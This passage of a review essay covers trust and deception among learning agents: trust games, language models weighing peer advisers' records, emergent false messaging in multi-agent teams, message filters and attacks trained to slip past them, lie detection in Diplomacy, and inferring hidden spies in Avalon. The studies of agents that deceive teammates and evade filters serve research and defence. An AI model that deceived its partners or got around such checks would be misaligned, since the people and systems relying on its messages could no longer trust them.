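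*Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) proves more generally that the trustor should send everything if pωg is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1, even if p and ω both fall in proportion to a power of x when the trustor sends less. In that case, pωg is calculated with the values of p and ω for a full investment. Sending half the money is therefore never a sensible compromise in a single decision where the trustor knows the odds. A small investment can still be a worthwhile test of an unfamiliar trustee, because it provides evidence at little risk.

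Nobandegani and colleagues then had a trustor use Thompson sampling to learn how often a trustee would return money. The trustor could send anything from nothing to everything, in steps of a tenth, and it counted how often each amount brought a return. The trustee was a fixed program. The trustor learned to send nothing when the trustee returned half the money half the time (pωg = 0.75), and to send everything when the trustee returned all the money half the time (pωg = 1.5). It knew in advance how much the trustee would return if it returned anything, so it had to learn only how often that happened. The trustor inferred from evidence whether its trustee was worth trusting, but it had 20,000 rounds with the same trustee.

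### How two learners come to trust each other

In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the trustee was learning too. Two Q-learners took turns in the two roles, and each kept a separate Q-table for each role. The trustor could send all its money or none, and the trustee could return half of the tripled amount or keep it all. Each agent chose according to what both had done in the previous round:

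| | Trustee returns half | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustor sends its money** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 3 |
| **Trustor keeps its money** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Trust usually developed when the agents had a low learning rate and gave a high weight to future rewards, for example 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. In these runs, trustees first learned that keeping the money paid more, and trustors responded by sending less. After about 100 rounds, trustees were receiving so little that they had little to gain from betrayal. They began to return money when they received it, trustors began to send more, and each change reinforced the other. An agent with a high learning rate overwrote its experience too quickly to benefit from it, while one that gave little weight to future rewards had no reason to give up money now. Frequent random moves also reduced trust.

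Trust also depended on the fraction that the trustee returned. It required ωg to be at least about 1, and it broke down if the trustee had to return more than about 80%. It was strongest when the trustee could keep at least half, which a rough calculation may explain. A trustee that betrays takes the whole pot once and then misses the next one, so over two rounds the trustee earns more by being honest if it keeps more than half of each pot.

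*Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems* (2023) reports similar results for deep Q-networks trained by playing one another, without any data on human behaviour. Under certain conditions, the networks' decisions resembled those of people. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Building socially intelligent AI*, an article from one researcher's university, the team says the agents learned "as fixed partners". The level of cooperation depended, but not linearly, on the length of the agents' memory and the weight of future rewards.

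High returns do not guarantee trust. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026) studied Q-learners with fixed roles as trustor or trustee. In settings with high returns, learning reduced trust, and feedback through the payoffs reinforced the decline.

### A shared habit or a judgement about the partner

Zheng and colleagues' trustors ended up sending money after the trustee had chosen to return it and withholding money after the trustee had chosen to keep it. Such a trustor would stop sending money after one loss to a stranger that always kept it, but would continue with an honest stranger. Like tit-for-tat, it would judge partners only by their last move, so it would withhold money after a single lapse even if thousands of honest rounds had come before.

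The trustors could also see what the trustee had chosen even in rounds when they sent no money. In an ordinary trust game, a trustor that keeps its money does not find out whether the trustee would have returned it, so it cannot notice that a trustee that used to cheat has stopped.

The high levels of trust that Zheng and colleagues found are better evidence that two learners formed a habit together than that they could choose partners. Each pair had the same learning settings and played for up to 100 million rounds. The researchers also placed 50 learners in a ring, where each could trust one neighbour without trusting the other, and about 70% of the behaviour settled on trusting and repaying. But all 50 learned in the same way, so none of them had to identify a fixed exploiter.

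*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) describes a more suitable test. One agent repeatedly meets four scripted partners and decides how much to invest in each, from 0 to 5. A partner may be a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter or a random player, and the agent does not know which. Each partner also has a hidden attitude towards the agent, which can change with how much the agent invests. An agent that trusted every partner equally would do badly, because it would lose to the exploiter whatever it gained from the others.

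### Trust as a measure of how things are going

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, made trust a separate quantity in the agent. Their method, Emergent Trust Learning, can be added to an ordinary learner such as Q-learning. The agent keeps a trust value T between −1 and 1 and changes it after each step by

αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

Here s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, and d measures harm, risk or unfairness. T̄ is a long-term average of trust, and the last term pulls the current value back towards it. The numbers α, β and γ set the strength of the three effects. When trust is high and conditions are stable, the agent mostly uses the behaviour it has learned. Otherwise it experiments more.

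The signals s and d come from the agent's own rewards and what it can observe nearby, such as how much food remains. The agent does not need to know who its partners are or see what they did, so its trust would fall after a poor harvest much as it would after a theft.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method in a grid world where agents collected resources from tiles that then needed time to recover. Over 30 runs, agents with the trust value had fewer conflicts and left more resources on the map than the same learners without it.

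The second environment was a four-floor tower with one agent on each floor. The agents' floors changed at random every round. A platform with four units of food started at the top and moved down, and each agent could take up to two units. If the two highest agents took two each, the others got nothing. The agents' rewards depended only on what they ate and whether they starved. Learners with the trust value succeeded more than 90% of the time, while ordinary Q-learning and another standard method never reached stable cooperation.

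The success rate was already high at the start of training, so it shows little about what the agents learned. In a more informative second run, Chen and colleagues forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes, which kept the success rate near zero. Once the agents could choose, the rate climbed back above 90% after about 3,000 episodes. The agents had regained a general willingness to show restraint in the group, since they did not track one another and could not reward or punish a particular neighbour.

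In the third environment, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agent played one partner at a time. It started each 500-round game with no knowledge of earlier opponents and no label for its current partner, but it changed its behaviour in response to evidence from the game. With partners that reciprocated, its trust rose and the pair settled close to mutual cooperation. With a constant defector, it lost some early rounds and then cooperated less.

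Chen and colleagues ranked the strategies by the share of games in which they averaged more than 2.5 points per round, and the trust learner came first. This measure cannot show how well an agent protects itself from a constant defector, because no agent can average more than 1 point against one. It does reward agents for telling some other opponents apart. Against a partner that moves at random, tit-for-tat averages 2.25 points and constant defection averages 3, but against tit-for-tat an agent must cooperate to average more than 2.5. An agent that cooperated with reciprocators and defected against random players would therefore rank above both tit-for-tat and constant defection. The trust learner may have done this, but the success rates combine all opponents, so they cannot confirm it.

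A single trust value is enough in a game with one partner. If the agent dealt with an honest driver and a thief on alternate days, the same value would rise and fall with both, and the agent would treat them alike.

### Choosing among advisers by their records

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that must choose among several partners. A language model receives a multiple-choice question, the answers of four named peers, and a record of how those peers answered five earlier questions. The record doesn't show which earlier answers were right, so the model has to work that out from its own knowledge, decide which peers are reliable, and use that judgement to answer a question it may not be able to answer alone.

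Zhou and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning. In preliminary tests with two peers, the models made little use of the peers' track records. The researchers reversed the peers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on track records should have done much worse, but on one set of maths problems, the accuracy of a model with access to the peers' reasoning fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It was judging the current answers by how convincing they looked. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

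Epistemic Context Learning therefore divides the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the record and summarises how reliable each peer is. In one version, it must also name the most trustworthy peer.
2. The model sees its own summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but no longer the record itself.

Smaller models also received a training reward for naming the right peer. When Zhou and colleagues gave this reward without the separation, to a model that saw everything together, the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. Its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in the version where peers gave only their answers.

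The researchers used one language model to write the answers for all four peers, so the peers wrote in much the same style. For the good peer, they always gave the model the correct answer to justify. For the three misleading peers, they always asked it to introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer.

These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, when the peers gave only their current answers without reasons. The last column reverses the good peer's reliability on the final question:

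| Model | Named the good peer | Correct without records | Correct with records | Correct after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3-4B** | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| **Qwen 3-8B** | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Most models found the good peer more than 90% of the time, and all of them gave better answers with the records. But a model could identify the good peer without always following its advice. GPT-5-mini named the good peer in almost every case yet answered only 87.8% of the questions correctly, so it must sometimes have overruled a peer that was always right. Gemini 3 Flash made nearly full use of the good peer's advice and lost far more when that peer failed. Giving more weight to a good record helps a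 model more but also makes it easier to mislead with that record.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was harder for the small models. They picked the good peer 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 85% to 92.5% for the larger models and 25% by chance. The small models could probably have done better with the knowledge they had. Qwen 3-4B answered 55% of GPQA questions correctly alone. If it had answered the five earlier questions and chosen the peer that agreed with it most often, it would have found the good one about three times in four, assuming its mistakes were spread evenly among the misleading peers.

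Picking the right peer led to better answers on GPQA. Qwen 3-8B answered 75% of the questions correctly when it had chosen the good peer and 33.3% when it had not. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 100% and 66.7%, but the test had only 40 questions, and the 66.7% is based on three cases.

Records helped less consistently when the four peers were different language models, all trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro gained little from identifying the strongest peer, probably because that peer was Gemini 3 Flash, a closely related model that could offer little information Gemini 3 Pro lacked.

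### Why a good record is not good will

A record of correct answers shows that a peer knew the answers and chose to give them, but not why. In *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) argue that people choose partners by their intentions as well as their past results, and that doing so gives better predictions. A selfish partner may help now to exploit the other player later, and a helpful one may fail through bad luck.

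Suppose an honest driver delivers any load 95% of the time, while an opportunist delivers cheap parcels just as reliably but steals jewellery nine times out of ten. If an agent initially considers the two equally likely, twenty deliveries of cheap parcels leave the odds at 1 to 1, because both drivers are equally likely to produce any given record. An agent that considers only the driver's past success rate will expect a delivery of jewellery to succeed about 95% of the time, but at even odds the chance is 52.5%. One successful delivery of jewellery would raise the odds that the driver is honest to 9.5 to 1.

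Bad luck can make an honest driver look dishonest. If a flood closes the road, neither an honest driver nor a dishonest one can deliver, so the failure is no evidence about honesty. An agent that looked only at results would still count it against the driver, while one that considered the circumstances would keep its opinion of the driver and perhaps avoid that road.

How much a partner gave up can also help reveal its intentions. Heintz and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought better of someone who gave up a lot to provide a small benefit than of someone who gave up almost nothing to provide a large one.

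An agent deciding whom to trust has to estimate both good will and ability. A skilled hunter who keeps most of the meat may be a worse companion than a mediocre one who shares it. According to fieldwork cited by Heintz and colleagues, hunters among the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Australia, most often chose generous companions, and skill mattered less. Ability may matter more for advice on a hard science question, since a well-meaning peer that does not know the answer is of little use.

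An agent has most reason to infer a partner's intentions when the task or the partner's incentives change. If it will only ever send cheap parcels by the same road, it needs almost nothing beyond the delivery record. Much of the evidence that Heintz and colleagues review also concerns whether people consider intentions, which is easier to establish than how much doing so improves their accuracy.

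Zhou and colleagues tested only reliability. Their misleading peers were wrong on every question because the researchers had told a model to make them wrong, so the peers had no motive to be honest on some questions and not others. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may rely too heavily on peers that later fail or become compromised. Testing whether models can recognise ill will would require peers that gain from misleading the agent on certain questions and answer the rest honestly. Because their records on the other questions would be perfect, the agent would have to notice what they stood to gain from misleading it on the next one.

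## Learning which messages to believe

A partner with a perfect record can still mislead an agent when the partner has something to gain, and a stranger has no record. In either case, the agent can better judge how far to believe a message by considering what the sender would gain from being believed.

This matters most for cheap talk, where the sender faces no penalty for lying. As *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains, lying is not a problem when agents' interests coincide, because then communication can only raise their payoffs. When their interests diverge, theory does not guarantee that messages will mean anything.

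### Two roads and a flood

Suppose a north road and a south road lead to a depot, and a flood has closed one of them. Each is equally likely to be open. A driver earns 10 points for getting through and nothing for getting stuck, so guessing earns 5 on average. A local who has seen the flood tells the driver either "north" or "south".

If the local also earns 10 points when the driver gets through, the local does best to name the open road, and the driver does best to follow the advice. The message is then worth 5 points to the driver. The two could equally well use "north" to mean the south road, as long as both had learned to.

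If the local is a rival that gains when the driver gets stuck, the words cannot keep a stable meaning. If the driver believed the rival, the rival would send it down the closed road. If the driver learned to do the opposite of what it was told, the rival would start telling the truth. This is Matching Pennies again, and the driver can do no better than ignore the message and guess.

Interests can also partly overlap. Suppose the local earns 10 points if the driver gets through, but also owns a café on the north road. The café earns the local b points whenever the driver goes that way, even if the driver gets stuck. When the north road is open, the local gains by saying so. When the south road is open, telling the truth earns the local 10 points and lying earns it b.

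| Local | North road open | South road open | Value of the message to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares the driver's interest** | Says "north" | Says "south" | 5 |
| **Café worth 4 points** | Says "north" | Says "south" | 5 |
| **Café worth 15 points** | Says "north" | Says "north" | 0 |
| **Rival** | No stable rule | No stable rule | 0 |

The driver can therefore believe a local with selfish motives, provided that the local would lose more than it gained by lying.

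A driver that doesn't know whether a local is a friend or a rival should weigh the message by how likely the local is to be a friend. If friends tell the truth, rivals lie, and 70% of locals are friends, the named road is open 70% of the time and following the advice earns 7 points on average. If only half are friends, the message is worthless. If most are rivals, the driver might try doing the opposite, but then both kinds of local would have reason to change what they say.

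### Negotiators that learned to talk

In these examples the words already have a meaning. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether learning agents could give meaning to arbitrary symbols. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own hidden value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10. They took turns making proposals, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest one. If neither accepted within a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing.

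The agents could have two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposed division, which took effect if accepted. The other carried strings of symbols that committed nobody to anything. Selfish agents learned to maximise their own reward, and prosocial agents the sum of both rewards. The table gives the joint reward as a fraction of the highest possible:

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
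|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| **Prosocial** | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The symbols helped only the prosocial agents. The selfish agents' messages mostly repeated a single symbol. To check what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from the messages and the item pool. It predicted 81% of the second player's values correctly with prosocial agents, compared with 25% with selfish agents and 20% by chance. It recovered little about the first player in either case. In the prosocial pairs, the second player revealed its values and the first used them to choose a good division of the items.

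Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, but the result is narrower, because the selfish agents had some common interest. An agent that prefers peppers and one that prefers cherries can both gain from a trade, and the selfish agents reached better divisions when they could see proposals. With only the symbol channel, however, agents accepted proposals without seeing them, so a proposer could claim every item whatever it had said. The selfish agents did tend to take turns claiming everything. They also had no memory of earlier games, so a liar risked no punishment. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would make such messages more credible.

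In another experiment, one agent negotiated with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. When each partner had a name tag, the agent's learned representations of the tags fell into groups that matched the partners' motives, although nobody had told it their motives. A selfish agent could use this to exploit prosocial partners. In one setting with visible proposals, the tags raised its reward against the community's only prosocial member from 81% to 96% of the maximum. But the partners were the same in training and testing, so the agent had learned to recognise individuals and might not have recognised a prosocial stranger.

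### False messages in a cooperative team

A selfish agent can gain more by lying to partners that already believe its messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained teams of agents on a grid to share what they saw. Each agent encoded its observations as a list of numbers and sent the list to any agent within range. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained it while keeping the others' behaviour fixed. Its reward depended only on its own success, with no term for lying or harming others.

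They used three tasks:

- In coverage, six agents explored a map with obstacles, and each earned a reward for entering a square that nobody had visited.
- In split coverage, only squares on the right-hand side of the map earned a reward.
- In path planning, 16 agents each had to reach a goal and stay there, and no two could occupy the same square.

The table gives the average return per agent. In the "silent" condition, the self-interested agent could not send messages.

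| Task and agent | Fully cooperative team | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage, team member** | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| **Coverage, self-interested** | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| **Split coverage, team member** | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| **Split coverage, self-interested** | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
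| **Path planning, team member** | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| **Path planning, self-interested** | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. To see what the messages meant to the team, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to turn honest messages back into the observations behind them. In the coverage task, this network decoded the self-interested agent's messages into a false map of where that agent had been. The messages therefore gave the other agents wrong estimates of what remained to explore. This counts as deception by its effect, whether or not the agent had anything like an intention to deceive.

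The false messages made no difference when each side had its own part of the map and the two sides could not compete for squares. We would expect this from the example of the two roads, since a local with nothing to gain from a wrong turn has no reason to cause one.

The training method made manipulation easier to learn because it adjusted the agent's messages according to how the other agents' responses affected that agent's reward. An agent that had to discover by trial and error which lies worked would probably have taken longer.

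Once the team could train again, its members recovered most of their losses, and the self-interested agent ended up earning less than it had while silent. However, the team had learned to cope with one particular liar, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to later work to study what happens when both sides keep learning.

### Three ways to check a message

A team that meets a liar in the middle of a task has no time to retrain. Researchers have tried several checks that an agent can apply to messages as they arrive:

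| Check | Evidence used | What the agent needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency with neighbours** | Messages from nearby agents and their relative positions | A model of how honest reports vary with position |
| **Anomaly detection and repair** | The message itself | Training on messages labelled as honest or false, with the originals |
| **Words against actions** | The sender's reported observation and its next move | The rule by which an honest sender chooses its moves |

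Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, developed the check against neighbours. Two robots standing side by side see much the same scene, so their honest reports should largely agree. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how a quantity varies from place to place, learns from honest messages how closely reports should match at different distances. The receiver then compares three explanations for each neighbour's message:

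- the neighbour is reporting what it sees;
- it is describing a believable scene that has nothing to do with its surroundings;
- it is describing a scene that would be unlikely anywhere.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the neighbour is truthful, and the receiver multiplies the message's influence by that probability.

In one test, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. At most one of them was uncooperative. A faulty agent sent misleading messages without any aim. A naive one had learned to mislead agents that had no filter. A cautious one kept its messages within the normal range in case there was a filter, and an omniscient one had trained against the actual filter. The honest agents' accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, was as follows, with a dash where the paper gives no separate figure:

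| Filter | All honest | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| **Plausibility of each message alone** | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| **Consistency with neighbours** | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

Checking each message by itself stopped the naive liar but not a liar that had learned to describe believable scenes. A believable scene can pass this check even when it contradicts what the neighbours report.

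The filter also needs a limit on how many liars it allows for. In a group of eight with two cautious liars, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two and 57.8% when it allowed for only one. Allowing for too many lowered accuracy only slightly, from 76.8% to about 75% when there was one liar and the filter allowed for two or three.

Mitchell and colleagues then returned to the coverage task. Without the filter, a self-interested agent eventually covered 43% of the open area, compared with 10% for the average team member. With the filter, the figures were 14% and 17%. But an agent that had trained against the filter covered 31%, compared with 13% for the average team member.

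Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can stop every liar without also harming honest teams, because a capable enough adversary can send messages indistinguishable from honest ones. They therefore judge a filter by how much damage the best attack can still do. Early in the coverage task, the strongest attack cut the group's total coverage by 37% when there was no filter, while an attack designed to get past the filter cut it by 21%.

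### Repairing false messages

Discarding a false message also discards any true information in it. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tried to recover the original message instead. Their attacker learned to alter one team member's messages to reduce the team's reward, but left that member's actions alone to avoid suspicion. In the defence, one neural network estimated how likely each message was to need repair, and a second tried to restore the messages the first picked out.

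In a game where three predators chased prey, the attack cut the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another. The defence brought the return close to its original level. In a simple traffic game, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and rose to 96.4% with the defence. The defence needed both of its networks, one to pick which messages to repair and one to repair them. The team did badly when random choices replaced either one.

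This detector had learned from labelled examples from one attacker. When Xue and colleagues kept the defence fixed and let the attacker train again, the predators' return fell by about 30% in one version and 20% in the other. The researchers then trained the defence against a growing collection of attackers, each trained to exploit the defences so far. Across six tasks, this improved the team's return by 2% to 11% over a defence trained in the ordinary way.

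### Comparing words with actions

Both checks depend on what honest messages look like, which changes if the team keeps learning. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) looked at what senders did after reporting, in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. Each agent sent its observation in a readable form. The receiver worked out what it would have done with that observation and compared this with the sender's actual move. A move almost as good as the best one available counted as consistent with the report. The receiver started by trusting everyone, then adjusted its trust in each sender as consistent and inconsistent moves added up.

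Suppose a robot reports that the corridor to its left is unexplored and the one to its right is already explored. If it then turns right, either its report was false or it is not pursuing the team's goal. Either way, the other robots have reason to discount its messages.

In the coverage task, the check on actions did about as well as a simple message filter. Piazza and Behzadan then let the team retrain, which changed how its members encoded their messages. The filter began rejecting honest messages because they looked unfamiliar, while the check still worked. The filter was a basic version, though, without the model of neighbours' positions. The check also made mistakes, distrusting honest agents more often than it trusted the liar.

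Checking messages against behaviour works only if the receiver knows how an honest sender would act. Piazza and Behzadan's cooperative agents all followed the same rule, so each could use its own behaviour as a guide. Team members with different jobs would need to share their decision rules with each other. A liar that knew about the check could also act out its story, but doing so would hinder its own goal. The robot that wanted the right-hand corridor for itself would have to turn left and stay out of that corridor for a while to be believed.

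### Uncooperative answers to questions

An agent talking to one person has no neighbouring reports to compare and may not be able to observe the person's actions, but it can choose what to ask. Sicilia, Healy and colleagues studied this in *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue* (2022) using GuessWhat?!, a game in which a questioner tries to identify a secret object in a picture. The answerer knows the object and can reply "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

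The researchers paid people to mislead an automatic questioner and collected 3,746 games. The questioner found the object in 19% of them, whereas similar questioners had succeeded 52.3% of the time with a cooperative program. In 19% of the games, the person gave the same answer to every question. Other people gave the opposite of the right answer, or picked another object and answered as if it were the secret one.

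These strategies differ in how much they reveal. Someone who always gives the opposite answer, like the local who says "north" for the south road, is as informative as an honest person once the questioner notices the pattern. Someone who describes another object gives consistent answers, so the questioner cannot find a contradiction.

Sicilia and colleagues trained a program to imitate the human deceivers. A new questioner then faced either this program or a cooperative one, without knowing which. After five questions, it had to guess the object and which program had answered. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that better questions about the object also help expose a deceiver, without any special questions for that purpose, if the deceiver is effective, meaning that the questioner makes little progress whatever it asks. Better questions then lead to more progress only with cooperative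 answerers, which makes the two kinds of conversation easier to tell apart.

The experiments supported this. A questioner trained only to find the object was much better than chance at recognising deceivers, and better than one that had only learned to copy human questions. A questioner trained only to recognise deceivers was poor at finding the object. However, Sicilia and colleagues used the same deceiver program in training and testing, so the questioner may have learned that program's habits.

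### Offers that are too good to be true

In a negotiation, an agent can also examine what the other side would gain from being believed. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players make deals in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can promise support and attack instead.

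The detector first converts a message into the move that the proposer requests and the move that it promises. It then uses the value function of Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how well each player would do under different combinations of moves. Let U_R and U_P be the prospects of the recipient and the proposer. In each bracket below, the recipient's move comes first:

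- bait = U_R(requested, promised) − U_R(own plan, promised)
- switch = U_R(requested, promised) − U_R(requested, betrayal)
- edge = U_P(requested, betrayal) − U_P(own plan, betrayal)

The bait is what the recipient gains by agreeing if the proposer keeps its promise, and the switch is what the recipient loses by agreeing if the proposer breaks it. The edge is what a treacherous proposer gains from the recipient's agreement.

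For the stranger with the van, the bait is 10 − 4 = 6 points, and the switch is 10 − 0 = 10. If the goods are worth 8 points to a thief, the edge is 8. An honest stranger making the same offer would produce the same three numbers, because they measure the temptation to cheat, not the stranger's intentions. The detector therefore combines them with a numerical summary of the message's wording, and a small neural network trained on labelled messages classifies the message.

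Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. They compared it with two versions of a method using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. In one version, the model judged each message using the board position and the moves that Cicero predicted for the sender. In the other, it flagged a message if at least half of the promised moves differed from the predicted ones. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

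| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| **Detector with proposals corrected by hand** | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| **Llama, direct judgement** | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| **Llama, comparison of moves** | 0.147 | 0.065 |

The detector caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm, over a message in which Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Judging the messages directly, Llama caught more than half of the lies but also flagged 412 honest messages. Its precision was 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random, since 8% of them were lies. Llama tended to treat any departure from Cicero's predictions as a lie, although a player often has several sensible moves. A larger or newer model might do much better.

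The detector's precision was lower on a second set of games, which people had played alongside Cicero. Reviewers compared the senders' promises with their final moves and confirmed 72.7% of the messages the detector had flagged. They confirmed 28.2% of those flagged by Llama's comparison of moves.

The detector missed 61 lies in the first test, and 41 of them contained no proposal that it could evaluate. A player can also mislead others by feigning loyalty, inventing an excuse or withholding information. The method depends on a good estimate of both players' prospects. Cicero provides this for Diplomacy, but an agent that cannot see its partner's payoffs would lack it.

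A warning from Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector is therefore much more informative than the absence of one. Flagged messages were lies 95% of the time. Among the 980 messages it did not flag, about 6% were lies, compared with 8% of all messages, so a player has little reason to trust an offer just because the detector did not flag it.

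## Finding hidden opponents in a group

Judging one partner's promise is harder when several people are talking and some of them secretly belong to an opposing team, as in hidden-role games. The opponents usually know one another, while most of the loyal players know only their own role. A loyal agent shares all its interests with some players and none with the others, and must work out which players are on its side.

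### Avalon and one failed mission

Researchers often use *The Resistance: Avalon*, a board game, to study this problem. In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are spies who know each other's roles. One loyal player, Merlin, also knows who the spies are but has to hide it. If the loyal side wins, a spy called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and the spies win instead if the guess is correct.

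The game has up to five rounds. In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and all five players vote openly on the proposal. If most reject it, the next player makes a proposal, and the spies win the game after five rejections in a row. The players on an approved mission secretly choose success or failure. Loyal players must choose success, spies may choose either, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone learns how many players chose failure, but not who they were. The loyal players win if three missions succeed, and the spies win if three fail.

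Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat go on a mission while Dan and Eve stay behind, and the mission fails with one vote for failure. Before the mission there were 10 possible pairs of spies. For each pair, any of the three loyal players could be Merlin and either spy could be the Assassin, which makes 60 role assignments in total. The failure shows that at least one of Ann, Ben and Cat is a spy, so it rules out the pair of Dan and Eve and removes 6 of the 60 assignments.

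How much a player learns from this depends on whether that player went on the mission. If Ann, who went, is loyal, she started with six possible pairs of spies and now has five. If Dan, who stayed behind, is loyal, he also started with six but can't eliminate any. Only Eve stayed behind with him, so he already knew that at least one of the two spies was on the mission.

Dan can still learn from probabilities. Suppose each spy on a mission chooses failure 80% of the time, independently of the other. If one spy went, the chance of exactly one vote for failure was 0.8. If both went, it was 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The result is therefore 2.5 times as likely if only one spy went, in which case Eve is the other spy. Although Eve took no part in the mission, Dan's belief that she is a spy rises from 50% to 71%.

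### How DeepRole chooses a move

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, combined both kinds of reasoning in a program called DeepRole. It starts by giving each of the 60 role assignments the same probability, and revises these after every public event:

new belief in an assignment ∝ starting belief × (0 if the events rule it out, otherwise 1) × (probability of each player's moves under that assignment, multiplied together)

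The middle factor carries out the elimination, which the last factor cannot do because it is calculated for each player separately. If Ann, Ben and Cat are all loyal, each would certainly have chosen success, so the product of their three probabilities is 1 even though the mission failed.

DeepRole also uses public results to work out hidden moves. For instance, if Ann is the only spy on a failed mission under one assignment of roles, then under that assignment she must have chosen failure. The program makes this deduction separately for each assignment, so it can calculate how likely Ann's choice was.

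DeepRole chooses its own moves and predicts those of others using counterfactual regret minimization, a method that had worked well in poker. The program simulates play in which it controls every player. For each action, it keeps a running total, called the action's regret, of how much better the player would have done with that action than with the current strategy. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their regrets, treating any negative total as zero. If approving a team has a regret of 3 and rejecting it has 1, the program approves it 75% of the time in the next simulation.

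This process converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but is not guaranteed to with more players, so only experiments could show whether it would produce good play in Avalon.

Avalon is also too large to simulate to the end. From the players' points of view, the five-player game has at least 10⁵⁶ distinct situations, more than chess has positions. DeepRole therefore simulates only part of the game and uses a neural network to estimate how likely the loyal side is to win from there under each role assignment. It has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of successful missions, failed missions and rejected proposals. Serrino and colleagues trained them without records of human play, starting from the end of the game and using the later networks to help evaluate earlier positions.

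### DeepRole among bots and people

Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with five other programs, including one that tracked which role assignments were logically possible. They simulated more than 20,000 games for each mix of players. Whenever at least two of the other four players were DeepRole, the fifth player won more often as DeepRole than as any of the other programs. A version without the elimination step was weaker than an otherwise identical version with it.

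DeepRole also played 2,189 games with people on a popular Avalon website. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won:

| Other four players | Fifth player | All games | When loyal | When a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepRole** | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| **DeepRole** | Person | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| **People** | DeepRole | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| **People** | Person | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |

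The first two rows cover thousands of games and show a clear advantage for DeepRole. The third covers only 80 games, and DeepRole was a spy in 43 of them, more than the two in five expected under the rules. This inflated its overall score because spies win more often. DeepRole would have won about 58% of the time if the two roles were weighted as the rules assign them. That is still 10 percentage points better than a person, but the standard error is about 6 points, so its advantage in games with people is less certain.

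People could chat freely, but DeepRole sent no messages and ignored the ones it received, so all its evidence came from proposals, votes and mission results. When it was the only program in the game and on the loyal side, its belief moved quickly towards the true spies in games where three missions succeeded, but it had often failed to identify them in games where three missions failed.

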